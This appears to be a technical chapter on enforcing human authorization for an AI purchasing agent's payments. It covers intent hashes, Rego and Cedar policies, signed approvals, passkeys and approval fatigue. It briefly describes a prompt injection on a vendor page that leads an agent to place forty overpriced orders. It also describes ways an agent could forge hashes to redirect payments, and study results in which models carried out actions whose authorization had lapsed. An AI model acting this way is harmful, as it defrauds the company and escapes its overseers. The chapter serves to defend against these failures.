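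Fatmi's software removes more than RFC 8785 does. In one example, an email whose body ends in an extra space and whose metadata contains only a null value gets the same hash as an email without either. That is harmless if the email tool ignores both differences. Sending the tool the canonical object instead of the original call is safer, because the tool then receives exactly what the enforcement point hashed.

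RFC 8785 keeps the order of lists, so swapping two items changes the hash. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) lets the policy writer choose how to compare each argument. Web addresses and identifiers must match byte for byte. Some lists match if they have the same members in any order, but in itemized invoices each item must also appear the same number of times. Otherwise, an invoice that charges for an item twice would match one that charges for it once.

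### Computing the hash for Rego and Cedar

A Rego policy can compute the hash of the call itself:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    args := input.arguments
    object.keys(args) == {"amount_minor", "currency", "payee"}
    fields := [input.action, args.amount_minor, args.currency, args.payee]
    crypto.sha256(json.marshal(fields)) == input.context.authorized_hash
}
```

This rule puts the values in a list with a fixed order, so it doesn't need to sort field names. For the $800 payment, it hashes the text `["pay_supplier",80000,"USD","supplier-114"]`, and the program that authorizes payments has to hash the same text. The list includes the action so that an authorization to pay a supplier can't be used for another action with the same arguments. The line with `object.keys` rejects calls with extra arguments, which the hash wouldn't cover.

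Cedar can't compute a hash, so the enforcement point does this and passes the result as context:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless {
    context has authorized_hash &&
    context has call_hash &&
    context.call_hash == context.authorized_hash
};
```

If the enforcement point can't find an authorization, it should leave `authorized_hash` out. Code that fills both fields with empty text after an error would make them equal, and this policy would no longer block the payment.

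With either engine, `authorized_hash` has to come from a protected record or a token whose signature the enforcement point has verified. `call_hash` has to be computed from the arguments that the enforcement point will send. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so anyone can compute a valid hash of any payment. An agent that could supply `authorized_hash` could redirect a payment and submit the hash of the altered payment. If it could supply `call_hash`, it could change the payee and submit a copy of the authorized hash.

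A company doesn't need a hash if the enforcement point can look up the full description. A Cedar policy can then compare the two records directly with `==`, and a reviewer can see which field differs. Hashes are more useful when a token carries the authorization or when the description contains details that the enforcement point shouldn't store.

### What equal hashes leave open

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) specifies how a system should authorize one high-risk action and then let it run once. In its example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, to `beneficiary-alice`. The agent's software turns this request into one exact transfer of 7,500 USDC with a maximum fee of 25. The system checks that the transfer stays within the request's limits and complies with the company's policies, which Cedar or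 Rego can evaluate. It then issues a single-use grant tied to the transfer's hash. Changing the recipient to `beneficiary-bob` changes the hash, so the grant no longer works.

The request here allows a range of amounts, but the hash covers one transfer. Wu and colleagues require a value for every field that affects the action before the system decides. If the agent later chooses another amount, even one below 10,000, the system has to make a new decision.

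Wu and colleagues state that their procedure does not show whether the structured request captures what the person meant. It starts only after another component has turned the person's words into that request. Suppose two suppliers are called Acme and this component picks the wrong one. The description names the wrong supplier, the call matches the description, and the payment goes through. The same happens if the account number in the description came from a forged invoice, and the hash then protects the forged number from being changed. Checking the account against a supplier list that the agent can't edit could catch this error, but hashing the description again could not.

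Matching hashes also don't show that the tool does only what its arguments describe. Wu and colleagues assume that it does. A payment service could, for example, add a fee or convert the money at a poor exchange rate. Wu and colleagues include a maximum fee in the hashed object in their example, but the service could still charge more. If a call refers to a file, the hash should cover the file's contents as well as its name. Jing's measurements in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) showed that an approval had to bind to the exact bytes the system would execute.

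### Between the check and the payment

An authorization can lapse while the payment stays the same. Suppose a manager authorizes the $800 payment at 10:00 and withdraws the authorization at 10:05. When the payment leaves a queue at 10:10, its amount, currency and payee haven't changed, so the hashes still match.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) searched the security advisories of three deployed agent products for such failures and found 17 that the vendors had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, which is the kind of mismatch a complete hash can reveal. In the other five, an approval remained usable after something it depended on, such as a script or a policy, had changed. A hash of the call can reveal such a change only if the hash covers what changed.

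Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the authorization in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent. The check requires an approval that is still valid, current versions of the facts behind it, and a match with the exact effect, all belonging to one authorization. In one example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version and later revokes it. Approval 3 is still valid and version 8 is current, so a program that checks these facts separately would accept the change, although no valid approval covers version 8.

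Models didn't reliably notice such changes on their own. Santos-Grueiro gave five models the authorization rule and then changed the facts during their tasks. Without a notice, all five usually completed the tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the version of the code published all 12 changes whose approval had been revoked. A service that also checked the approval as it published let none of them be published. In a separate speed test, the added check took less than a millisecond on average, in an operation of roughly 50 milliseconds.

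An authorization can also include the surrounding facts. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a token carries one hash of the action and another of the data the decision relied on. If that data has changed, the agent can't use the token for the original action. Wu and colleagues similarly require the recorded facts to be identical when the agent uses its grant. Their example records an account balance of 10,000, so any other payment from the account would invalidate the grant even if enough money remained. A company should therefore record only the facts the authorization depends on.

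For supplier payments, the enforcement point can mark the authorization as used just before it contacts the bank:

```sql
UPDATE authorizations
SET state = 'used'
WHERE id = 'auth-71'
  AND state = 'issued'
  AND call_hash = :call_hash
  AND expires_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP;
```

If no row changes, the enforcement point refuses the payment. A withdrawal has to change the same row from `issued` to `revoked`, so whichever update reaches the database first takes effect. Two gateways also can't both use the authorization. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of single-use rule in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial.

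The test kept its data in one program's memory, so it could mark the authorization as used and carry out the action in a single operation. A company can do the same if the payment is an entry in its own database. An outside bank can't take part in that database operation, so there is a short gap between marking the authorization as used and the bank accepting the payment. If a manager withdraws the authorization during that gap, the enforcement point can no longer stop the payment.

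## Fresh human approval above a threshold

Two matching intent hashes show that the payment about to run is the one somebody authorized, but not who authorized it, whether the company lets that person make such decisions, or how long ago they decided. A payment above the purchasing agent's limits needs an approval that establishes all three, and the company accepts an approval for only five minutes.

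### Five conditions for an approval

A human attestation is signed evidence that an identified person approved a specified action at a stated time. For a $4,000 payment, it might contain these fields and a signature over all of them:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "apr-318",
  "approver": "maria.lopez",
  "action_hash": "9f2c...",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z"
}
```

The enforcement point should rely on it only if five conditions hold:

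| Condition | How to check it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| An identified person approved | Verify the signature with the key registered to Maria Lopez | A shared account or another program could supply the approval, and nobody could later ask the approver about it |
| That person had the authority | Look up her approval limit in the company's records | A new employee could approve a $9,000 payment |
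| She approved this exact action | Compare the hash with that of the pending payment | Her approval of $4,000 to one supplier would also cover $9,000 to another |
| She approved it recently | Compare the time with the clock | An approval from Monday would release the payment on Friday, after a dispute with the supplier had begun |
| Nobody has used the approval before | Mark `apr-318` as used when the payment goes out | One approval would release the same payment repeatedly |

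The attestation deliberately leaves out the approver's limit. Such a limit would be only a claim, like the entries on an agent card, and could be out of date if the approver had since changed jobs. The policy can also use the company's records to stop people from approving their own requests. If the employee who told the agent to buy something also approves the payment, nobody else has checked it.

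### Asking for approval from Rego and Cedar

The third answer that a Rego policy can return pauses the agent's run in AI SDK's package until someone responds. A simplified rule, without the daily limit, might be:

```rego
default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    payment_ok
    input.context.amount_cents <= 100000
} else := "allow" if {
    payment_ok
    approval_fresh
} else := "ask" if {
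    payment_ok
}
```

Here `payment_ok` stands for the conditions that an approval can't override, such as a valid amount, an approved supplier and the $10,000 maximum. A $4,000 payment without an approval reaches the last branch.

With Cedar, the enforcement point has to recognize the refusals that a person may lift. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, describe a protocol for agents that change shared systems, in which every proposal ends in approval, rejection or escalation. Their prototype uses Cedar. It treats Allow as approval and Deny as rejection, but escalates to a person when the rule has an annotation for human review. An annotation is a label that Cedar ignores when it decides but that other software can read. For the purchasing agent, such a rule might look like this:

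```cedar
@if_denied("ask")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless {
    context.amount_cents <= 100000 ||
    (context has approval_age_seconds &&
     context.approval_age_seconds >= 0 &&
     context.approval_age_seconds <= 300)
};
```

As with any forbid policy that reads the amount, the enforcement point has to validate the request first. A $4,000 payment then goes through four steps:

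1. Cedar denies the request and lists the forbid policies that applied.
2. If every policy on the list has the annotation, the enforcement point holds the payment and asks a person. If the list is empty or includes any other policy, it refuses.
3. When the person approves, the enforcement point verifies the attestation and adds its age to the context.
4. Cedar evaluates the whole request again, with current data, and only an Allow releases the payment.

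The last step is still necessary after a human approves the payment, because the approval satisfies only one rule. The company may have suspended the supplier while the payment waited.

The list of policies can also suggest that an approval would help when it wouldn't. Suppose the agent wants to pay $4,000 to a supplier that no permit policy covers. The only forbid policy that applies is the annotated one, so the enforcement point asks a manager, the manager approves, and Cedar still denies the payment. To avoid this, the enforcement point can first run a trial evaluation with an invented approval that is zero seconds old. If Cedar denies the payment in the trial, no approval could help, and the enforcement point doesn't need to ask for one. It must never release a payment because of the trial result.

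### Checks before Cedar decides

Cedar can't verify an attestation, so trusted code has to do it first. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) sets out an order for these checks. The agent requests an action, and a central service called the hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required. The agent collects this evidence from independent services, each of which signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent can't forge these statements because it doesn't have the signing keys.

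The hub then makes four checks, and rejects the request if any of them fails:

1. Each signature matches the key registered for that service.
2. Each statement contains this request's identifier.
3. No statement has expired.
4. No required statement is missing.

The hub copies facts into the context only after they are verified, then requests a decision from Cedar. In the paper's example, an agent wants to release new software, and the policy requires passing tests, at least two reviewer approvals and no serious security flaws. Since nothing else enters the context, the agent can't add an approval of its own.

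The random identifier ties a statement to one request but, unlike an intent hash, isn't computed from its contents, so a reviewer's signature over `int-7f3a` doesn't by itself show what the reviewer approved. The hub has to store the amount and payee under that identifier and use exactly those values. Putting the action's hash in the signed statement would let anyone check later that the action matches the approval, without relying on the hub's records.

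A valid signature also shows only that a service made a statement, not that the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a compromised service or a leaked key undermines every condition that depends on it. If one company server signs all managers' approvals, it needs as much protection as the payment system.

### The freshness window

The freshness window is the longest time allowed between an approval and the action that relies on it. The test has two ends:

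```text
0 <= time now - time of approval <= window
```

The lower end rejects approvals dated in the future. Suppose a computer with a wrong clock dates an approval 10:00 tomorrow. At 10:00 today its age is minus 24 hours, which is less than five minutes, so a test with only the upper end would accept it now and keep accepting it until 10:05 tomorrow. In Rego, both ends fit in one rule:

```rego
approval_fresh if {
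    approved := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.context.approved_at)
    age := time.now_ns() - approved
    age >= 0
    age <= 300000000000
}
```

The last number is five minutes in nanoseconds. Because the test is strict, an approver's phone clock that runs two seconds fast could cause a refusal. The company can allow a few seconds' difference, or have its own server record when the approval arrives.

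Salfeld-Nebgen's statements have an expiry time instead of an approval time. The service that signs the statement therefore decides how long the approval stays valid, while the formula above leaves that choice to whoever pays. The random identifier still helps, because nobody can sign a statement containing it before the hub issues it.

Neither method checks how old the information on the approver's screen was. A manager might open a request at 9:00, go to a meeting and approve it at 10:00. The approval is new, but the account details and balance on the screen are an hour old. The approval page can avoid this by reloading the facts before it accepts the approval. Facts can also change after the approval, a risk that the window limits but doesn't remove. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a short window or another check immediately before the action.

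### Signing one action with a passkey

A click on an "Approve" button is weak evidence of who approved, because any program that controls the browser session can click it. A passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys made for one website, gives better evidence. The private key is usually held in a phone's or computer's secure hardware, and the device signs with it only after its owner confirms, for example with a fingerprint.

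*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes using passkeys to approve single actions by agents. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys where the model can't reach them. A person first uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and the actions that need a new approval each time. When the agent requests one of the actions that need approval, the authenticator builds a record that includes the action, the service, the mandate's hash, a counter and a random challenge from the service. It sends a summary of the action to the person's device, and the person signs the record's hash with the passkey.

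The service checks the agent's signature and the person's. It also checks that the challenge is new and unused, that the counter has gone up, that the mandate permits the action and that the approval covers this record. Changing the amount would change the hash, and a second attempt would need a new challenge, so the approval works only once, for that exact action. The challenge also limits the approval's age without a clock, because nobody can sign a challenge before the service has sent it.

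The approver's authority still has to come from the company's records, since a passkey identifies Maria Lopez but doesn't include her spending limit. She also can't read a hash, so she depends on the software that displays the summary. If it displayed $400 while her passkey signed a record for $4,000, her signature would still be valid. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator displays the summary and runs separately from the agent. The proposal dates from November 2026, and Ganesan has not yet built a full version or measured its performance.

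### Approval rules in Dogwood

Dogwood policies can check a session's earlier events for an approval. An example policy in AgentCore's documentation lets an agent sell shares only if an `ApproveSale` call succeeded in the past hour, returned `approved: true`, and had the same stock and number of shares as the sale.

The rule doesn't check the price, which could fall a long way in an hour. The approval can also be reused, so the agent could keep selling 100 shares at a time until the hour ends. If the `ApproveSale` tool waits for a broker to sign, its result is good evidence of human approval, but if the agent can obtain `true` without involving anyone, the policy doesn't ensure that a person approved the sale.

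A second example, in AWS's guide to writing temporal policies, makes each approval good for one transfer. With shorter names, its condition is:

```text
!Action::"transfer_funds"::response{ eventResource: resource }
since within 1h
Action::"get_account_balance"::response{ eventResource: resource }
```

It holds if an approval completed in the past hour and no transfer has completed since. The "approval" here is an account lookup that the agent makes itself, so a company would have to replace it with a call that a person answers. AWS describes what happens when transfers follow one another: the first passes and the second fails. By the same logic, two transfers that start before either has finished would both pass:

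| Event | Completed transfers since the approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests the first transfer | 0 | allow |
| Agent requests the second while the first is running | 0 | **allow** |
| Both transfers finish | 2 | |
| Agent requests a third | 2 | refuse |

Changing `response` to `request` in the first line would not work, because each transfer would then match its own request. A better remedy is to give each approval an identifier, require every transfer to include it, and forbid a transfer if more than one request has used the same identifier:

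```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (
                Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.approvalId: context.input.approvalId
                } && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 1
};
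```

AgentCore authorizes one call at a time within a session, so the first request is already in the history when AgentCore evaluates the second. A separate policy has to check that the approval exists and covers this payment. If the bank rejects the transfer, the approval still counts as used, and a person has to approve again. The rule works only within one session, so an approval that several sessions could use needs a shared record, such as the database row that the enforcement point marks as used.

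Some payments need two approvers. AWS warns that `count` in AgentCore counts events, not people, so one manager who approves twice would satisfy a rule that requires two approvals. According to InfoQ, the open-source version of Dogwood has an operator for counting distinct values, but AgentCore's documentation lists only `count` and `sum`. In AgentCore, the approval tool would have to check that the two approvers are different people.

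### Choosing the threshold

Each review takes someone's time, so asking about every payment costs more than it saves. Reviewing a payment pays for itself if the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

```text
error rate × detection rate × amount > cost of one review
```

The error rate is the share of payments that are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of wrong payments that a reviewer notices. If 0.2% of payments are wrong, reviewers notice 80% of those and a review costs $5, the break-even amount is $5 / (0.002 × 0.8), or $3,125. These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this table:

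| Error rate | Detection rate | Cost of a review | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | $5 | $3,125 |
| 1% | 80% | $5 | $625 |
| 0.2% | 40% | $5 | $6,250 |
| 0.2% | 80% | $20 | $12,500 |

On the first row's figures, the purchasing agent's $1,000 threshold is too low, because reviewing a $1,000 payment costs $5 and prevents $1.60 of losses on average. The threshold would make sense if at least 0.625% of payments were wrong. A company that has just installed an agent doesn't know its error rate, so it has good reason to start with a low threshold and raise it later. If careful reviewers find no errors in 1,500 payments, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.2%.

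That estimate covers only ordinary mistakes. Someone who steers the agent with a forged invoice chooses when and how much it pays, so past payments are little help in estimating the chance of such fraud. The daily limit has to limit the loss from fraudulent payments below the threshold.

The formula also treats each error as a separate event, although an agent that makes a mistake once may repeat it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a purchasing agent that reads a hidden instruction on a vendor's web page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Catching the first order would have prevented the other thirty-nine. If each error costs forty times the payment amount, the break-even amount in the first row drops from $3,125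 to about $78.

Darapaneni and colleagues include this effect in a model of how many actions an agent should take without review:

```text
T(a) = c(1 - a) + h × a × (1 + βa)
```

`T` is the average cost per action, `a` the share of actions that nobody reviews, `c` the cost of a review, `h` the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and `β` a measure of how errors spread. If `h` is less than `c`, the cost is lowest at a = (c − h) / (2βh), or at a = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With `β` at 1.5, an agent whose expected harm is 30% of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. If the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the share falls to 8%, and above 100% someone should review every action. According to the book, nobody has measured these quantities for a working agent, so the model shows that more actions need review as expected harm rises, but a company can't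 use it to set its threshold.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An error costs less if the company can reverse it, so the formula can multiply the amount by the share the company does not expect to recover. If a company expects to recover 90% of mistaken card payments, the break-even for card payments rises from $3,125 to $31,250. It stays at $3,125 for irreversible bank transfers.

Darapaneni and colleagues take a stricter approach in a Rego policy that answers allow, review or deny. Each type of action has a maximum value for running without review, and they want a governance council, not a developer, to set it. The policy also considers whether the action is reversible and where the instruction came from. They ran it on seven types of action at six values, once for instructions from the person the agent works for and once for instructions found in retrieved content:

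| Action | Instruction from the person | Instruction from retrieved content |
|---|---|---|
| Read or draft | allow at any value | review |
| Update a record | allow below its limit | at least a review |
| Order, pay or delete | review at any value | deny |

In their summary, only seven combinations run without review. This doesn't fit their description of the results, since reads and drafts at six values each would already make twelve.

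Under this policy, a person would have to approve even the purchasing agent's $800 payment. This requirement is too strict for a company that pays hundreds of small invoices, but it makes sense for deleting records, where the harm has no obvious dollar value to compare with a limit. Refusing irreversible actions that originate in a document is useful at any amount, as long as the software around the model labels the origin correctly. Darapaneni and colleagues note that compromised software could mislabel it.

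The published code also has the weakness of Rego prohibitions. It allows an action if it is "not irreversible", and it calls an action irreversible only if the field `reversible` is false. If the field is missing, a payment below its limit counts as reversible and runs without review. A type of action with no limit in the stored data similarly has no maximum. Requiring positive evidence closes both gaps:

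```rego
may_run_alone if {
    input.action.reversible == true
    is_number(input.action.value)
    input.action.value <= data.limits[input.action.class]
}
```

The company should set `reversible` for each tool in advance, so that the model can't supply it.

### Approval rules in European payment law

Banks in the European Union have applied a similar rule to people's own payments since 2019. Strong customer authentication requires at least two kinds of proof from the payer, such as a password and a registered phone. For online payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must work only once, and only for that amount and payee.

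Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which contains the technical rules, exempts online payments of up to €30 as long as earlier exempt payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Like the purchasing agent's rules, it combines a limit on each payment with a running total, but the European total restarts when the customer authenticates rather than at midnight.

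Another exemption ties the threshold to the payment provider's fraud rate. A provider that judges a card payment low-risk can skip authentication up to €100 if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. The break-even formula likewise gives a higher threshold when the error rate is lower. Companies' dedicated payment systems can also be exempt if regulators find them equally secure, so a business can't assume its bank will ask a person to confirm the agent's payments.

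The Council of the European Union adopted the new Payment Services Regulation, which will replace these rules, by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 21 months after that, so the current rules should last until at least the second half of 2028. The regulation will cover strong customer authentication, but most of its technical standards are not due until 12 to 18 months after it enters into force, according to PwC (2026).

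### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

European law gives a bank a way to confirm a payment with a person who is present. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys), argues that today's payment systems are designed for such a person at the checkout and offer little support for authority delegated to software. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make this purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so neither works for a different checkout.

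The protocol has two modes. If the person is present, they see the final checkout and sign closed mandates for exactly that purchase. If the person is absent, they sign open mandates in advance with constraints such as running shoes for at most $120 from either of two shops. The agent later picks a purchase and signs the closed mandates with its own key, which is specified in the open mandates. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase satisfies the constraints.

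Only the first mode has a person approve the exact action. Open mandates are closer to capability tokens with a spending limit, and nobody checks the final price or product before payment. For the purchasing agent, open mandates would suit payments under $1,000, while larger payments would need a person to approve the closed mandates.

AP2 requires the consent screen to run on conventional code without a language model. It treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a model that wrote the screen's text could misdescribe the purchase. For open mandates, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. It also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, so that the agent doesn't use one mandate for several purchases. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though the protocol otherwise doesn't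 trust it, so a payment company should keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted. The rules may still change, because two FIDO Alliance working groups are continuing to standardize AP2.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to human approval is that people stop reading the requests. Someone who has approved a hundred correct payments expects the next one to be correct too. Darapaneni and colleagues say a queue is a formality if people approve its requests by reflex. Ganesan also expects approval fatigue, and writes that user studies are needed to find out whether people read such requests carefully.

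The share of requests that people approve says little about this. If 0.2% of an agent's payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. What counts is the detection rate, and more requests can lower it. Suppose a company reviews 40 payments a day, averaging $6,000, and then lowers its threshold and adds 160 payments averaging $1,500. Suppose also that the extra work cuts the detection rate from 80% to 40%. With an error rate of 0.2% and a cost of $5 per review, again as illustrations:

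| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 40 | 200 |
| Cost of reviews per day | $200 | $1,000 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Average loss prevented per day | $384 | $384 |

The company pays five times as much without preventing any more loss. On its largest payments, the average loss prevented falls from $384 to $192.

This is an argument for keeping approval but asking for it less often. The policy can refuse payments that nobody should be able to approve and allow routine ones within the daily limit. Ganesan's design requires approval only for actions that the mandate lists. A company could also approve a supplier's bank account once, when it changes, so that managers don't have to check the account number on every invoice.

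Better descriptions in approval requests should also help. A useful request includes the supplier's name, the amount, the matching invoice, whether the account has changed since the last payment, and the rule that made the payment wait, whereas "Allow pay_supplier?" gives the approver nothing to check. The rule can come from the reason the policy returns. The other facts should come from the company's records, because a steered model could write a convincing explanation for a wrong payment.

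A company can measure how often its approvers notice errors by adding test requests with known faults to the queue, such as a payment amount that doesn't match the invoice. The enforcement point must block these payments whatever the approver decides. The share of test requests that approvers reject is an estimate of the detection rate, which the company can use in the formula instead of an assumed 80%.

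## A complete payment policy in Rego and in Cedar

The purchasing agent's rules fit on a page in either language because the enforcement point does the work that needs keys, payment records or a hash function, and passes only the results to the policy.

### Facts the policy needs

| Field | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `token_valid` | The agent's token is genuine, current and unrevoked, and names this agent | The enforcement point's check of the token |
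| `hash_matches` | The payment is the one the company authorized and, if there is an approval, the one the approver signed | Hashes of the call about to run and of the signed records |
| `amount_cents` | The amount in US cents | The call about to run |
| `unapproved_today_cents` | Today's payments without approval, excluding this one | The payment ledger |
| `approval.signer` | The person who signed the approval | The verified signature |
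| `approval.signed_at` | The time of the approval | The signed attestation |

If nobody has approved the payment, the enforcement point leaves `approval` out. A $4,000 payment that Maria Lopez has approved looks like this:

```json
{
  "principal": "purchasing-agent",
  "action": "pay_supplier",
  "resource": "supplier-114",
  "context": {
    "token_valid": true,
    "hash_matches": true,
    "amount_cents": 400000,
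    "unapproved_today_cents": 200000,
    "approval": {
      "signer": "maria.lopez",
      "signed_at": "2026-12-05T10:02:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

Cedar has no clock, so the Cedar policy also needs the current time as input, here in a field called `now`. On AgentCore, AWS supplies the time as `context.system.now`. The enforcement point could instead calculate the approval's age and pass that, but *datetime extension* (2024), the proposal that added dates to Cedar, warns that calculating results beforehand makes authorization logic hard to audit.

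### The order of the checks

1. If the token is invalid or the hashes differ, refuse.
2. If the amount is zero, negative or above $10,000, refuse, even with an approval.
3. If the amount is at most $1,000 and brings the day's unapproved total to at most $5,000, pay.
4. If an authorized approver signed within the last five minutes, pay.
5. Otherwise, hold the payment and ask for approval.

The refusals come first so that managers never receive a request that their approval couldn't help.

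### The policy in Rego

```rego
package payments

default decision := "refuse"

decision := "allow" if {
    payment_ok
    may_run
} else := "ask" if {
    payment_ok
}

may_run if within_limits
may_run if approval_ok

# Conditions that no approval can lift
payment_ok if {
    input.principal == "purchasing-agent"
    input.action == "pay_supplier"
    input.context.token_valid == true
    input.context.hash_matches == true
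    is_number(input.context.amount_cents)
    input.context.amount_cents > 0
    input.context.amount_cents <= 1000000
}

# Payments that need no approval
within_limits if {
    input.context.amount_cents <= 100000
    input.context.amount_cents + input.context.unapproved_today_cents <= 500000
}

# An approval at most five minutes old
approval_ok if {
    approval := input.context.approval
    approval.signer in data.approvers
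    age := time.now_ns() - time.parse_rfc3339_ns(approval.signed_at)
    age >= 0
    age <= 300000000000
}
```

The two `may_run` rules are alternatives, so a payment can satisfy `may_run` by meeting the limits or by having an approval. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* recommends using `else` sparingly because it ties rules together. This policy uses `else` to keep the two branches from conflicting when a payment satisfies both, such as one for $800.

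When a fact is missing, the policy either refuses the payment or asks for a person's approval. Without an amount, `payment_ok` fails and the policy refuses the payment by default. Without the day's total, `within_limits` fails, so the payment waits for approval unless somebody has already approved it.

### The policy in Cedar

The Cedar version uses two actions, `pay_supplier` for making the payment and `request_approval` for asking a person about it:

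```cedar
@id("may-pay")
permit (
    principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
    action in [Action::"pay_supplier", Action::"request_approval"],
    resource
);

// Conditions that no approval can lift
@id("fixed-conditions")
forbid (
    principal,
    action in [Action::"pay_supplier", Action::"request_approval"],
    resource
)
unless {
    context.token_valid &&
    context.hash_matches &&
    context.amount_cents > 0 &&
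    context.amount_cents <= 1000000
};

// Payments outside the limits need a fresh approval
@id("approval-rule")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless {
    (context.amount_cents <= 100000 &&
     context.amount_cents + context.unapproved_today_cents <= 500000) ||
    (context has approval &&
     context.approval.signer in Role::"payment-approvers" &&
     context.now.durationSince(context.approval.signed_at) >= duration("0s") &&
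     context.now.durationSince(context.approval.signed_at) <= duration("5m"))
};
```

The schema makes every fact except the approval compulsory:

```cedar
entity Agent;
entity Supplier;
entity Role;
entity User in [Role];

type Payment = {
    token_valid: Bool,
    hash_matches: Bool,
    amount_cents: Long,
    unapproved_today_cents: Long,
    now: datetime,
    approval?: { signer: User, signed_at: datetime }
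};

action pay_supplier, request_approval appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent],
    resource: [Supplier],
    context: Payment
};
```

The enforcement point gets one of three outcomes from Cedar's two answers:

1. It validates the request against the schema, and refuses the payment if validation fails.
2. It queries Cedar about `pay_supplier`. If the answer is Allow, it makes the payment.
3. If the answer is Deny, it queries Cedar about `request_approval` with the same facts. Allow means that it holds the payment for a person, and Deny means that it refuses.
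4. If Cedar reports an error in either query, it refuses the payment.

The error check is essential because both limits are forbid policies, which Cedar skips if they fail.

### Eight requests

The agent has already spent $2,000 without approval today in requests 1 to 7, and $4,500 in request 8. The middle columns show which of the Rego rules succeed:

| | Payment | Approval | `payment_ok` | `within_limits` | `approval_ok` | Decision |
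|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | none | yes | yes | no | allow |
| 2 | $1,000 | none | yes | yes | no | allow |
| 3 | $1,000.01 | none | yes | no | no | ask |
| 4 | $4,000 | 4 minutes old | yes | no | yes | allow |
| 5 | $4,000 | 6 minutes old | yes | no | no | ask |
| 6 | $4,000, payee changed | 4 minutes old | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 7 | $12,000 | 1 minute old | no | no | yes | refuse |
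| 8 | $900 | none | yes | no | no | ask |

Cedar reaches the same decisions through its forbid policies:

| | Policy that forbids the payment | `pay_supplier` | `request_approval` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Allow | not needed | allow |
| 2 | none | Allow | not needed | allow |
| 3 | `approval-rule` | Deny | Allow | ask |
| 4 | none | Allow | not needed | allow |
| 5 | `approval-rule` | Deny | Allow | ask |
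| 6 | `fixed-conditions` | Deny | Deny | refuse |
| 7 | `fixed-conditions` | Deny | Deny | refuse |
| 8 | `approval-rule` | Deny | Allow | ask |

In request 8, the $900 payment is below the single-payment limit but would bring the day's total to $5,400, so `within_limits` fails in Rego. Because there is no approval, OPA moves on to the "ask" branch. In Cedar, `approval-rule` forbids the payment. That rule doesn't apply to `request_approval`, so the second query succeeds and the payment waits for a person.

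Request 7 has a valid approval, but the $12,000 amount fails `payment_ok`, which both branches of the Rego decision require. In Cedar, `fixed-conditions` covers both actions, so the enforcement point can neither make the payment nor request approval for it. In request 6, the changed payee makes `hash_matches` false, with the same result.

### What a second query or an annotation costs

The second query takes little time and runs only when Cedar has denied the payment. The bigger drawback is that every new prohibition has to name both actions. If a colleague forbids `pay_supplier` for suspended suppliers but forgets `request_approval`, the enforcement point sends managers approval requests for payments that Cedar will deny anyway.

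Annotating `approval-rule` with `@if_denied("ask")` avoids the extra action and the second query, but it moves part of the decision into the code that reads the annotation. Cedar accepts any annotation, so a misspelled one causes no error, and the enforcement point refuses payments it should have held for approval.

That code can grow large. *feat* (scoropeza, 2026), a change merged into an AWS sample project for coding agents in May 2026, labels each prohibition as hard or soft and keeps the two kinds in separate policy sets. The program evaluates the hard set first, and a person can approve only what the soft set blocks. Each set needs its own general permit, because otherwise Cedar would deny every call that no rule mentions. When the program loads the policies, it has to reject rules without a label or identifier, and identifiers that appear in both sets. The project also uses two Cedar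 packages, one for Python and one for TypeScript, which return the list of deciding policies under slightly different names, so the developers run the same test requests through both.

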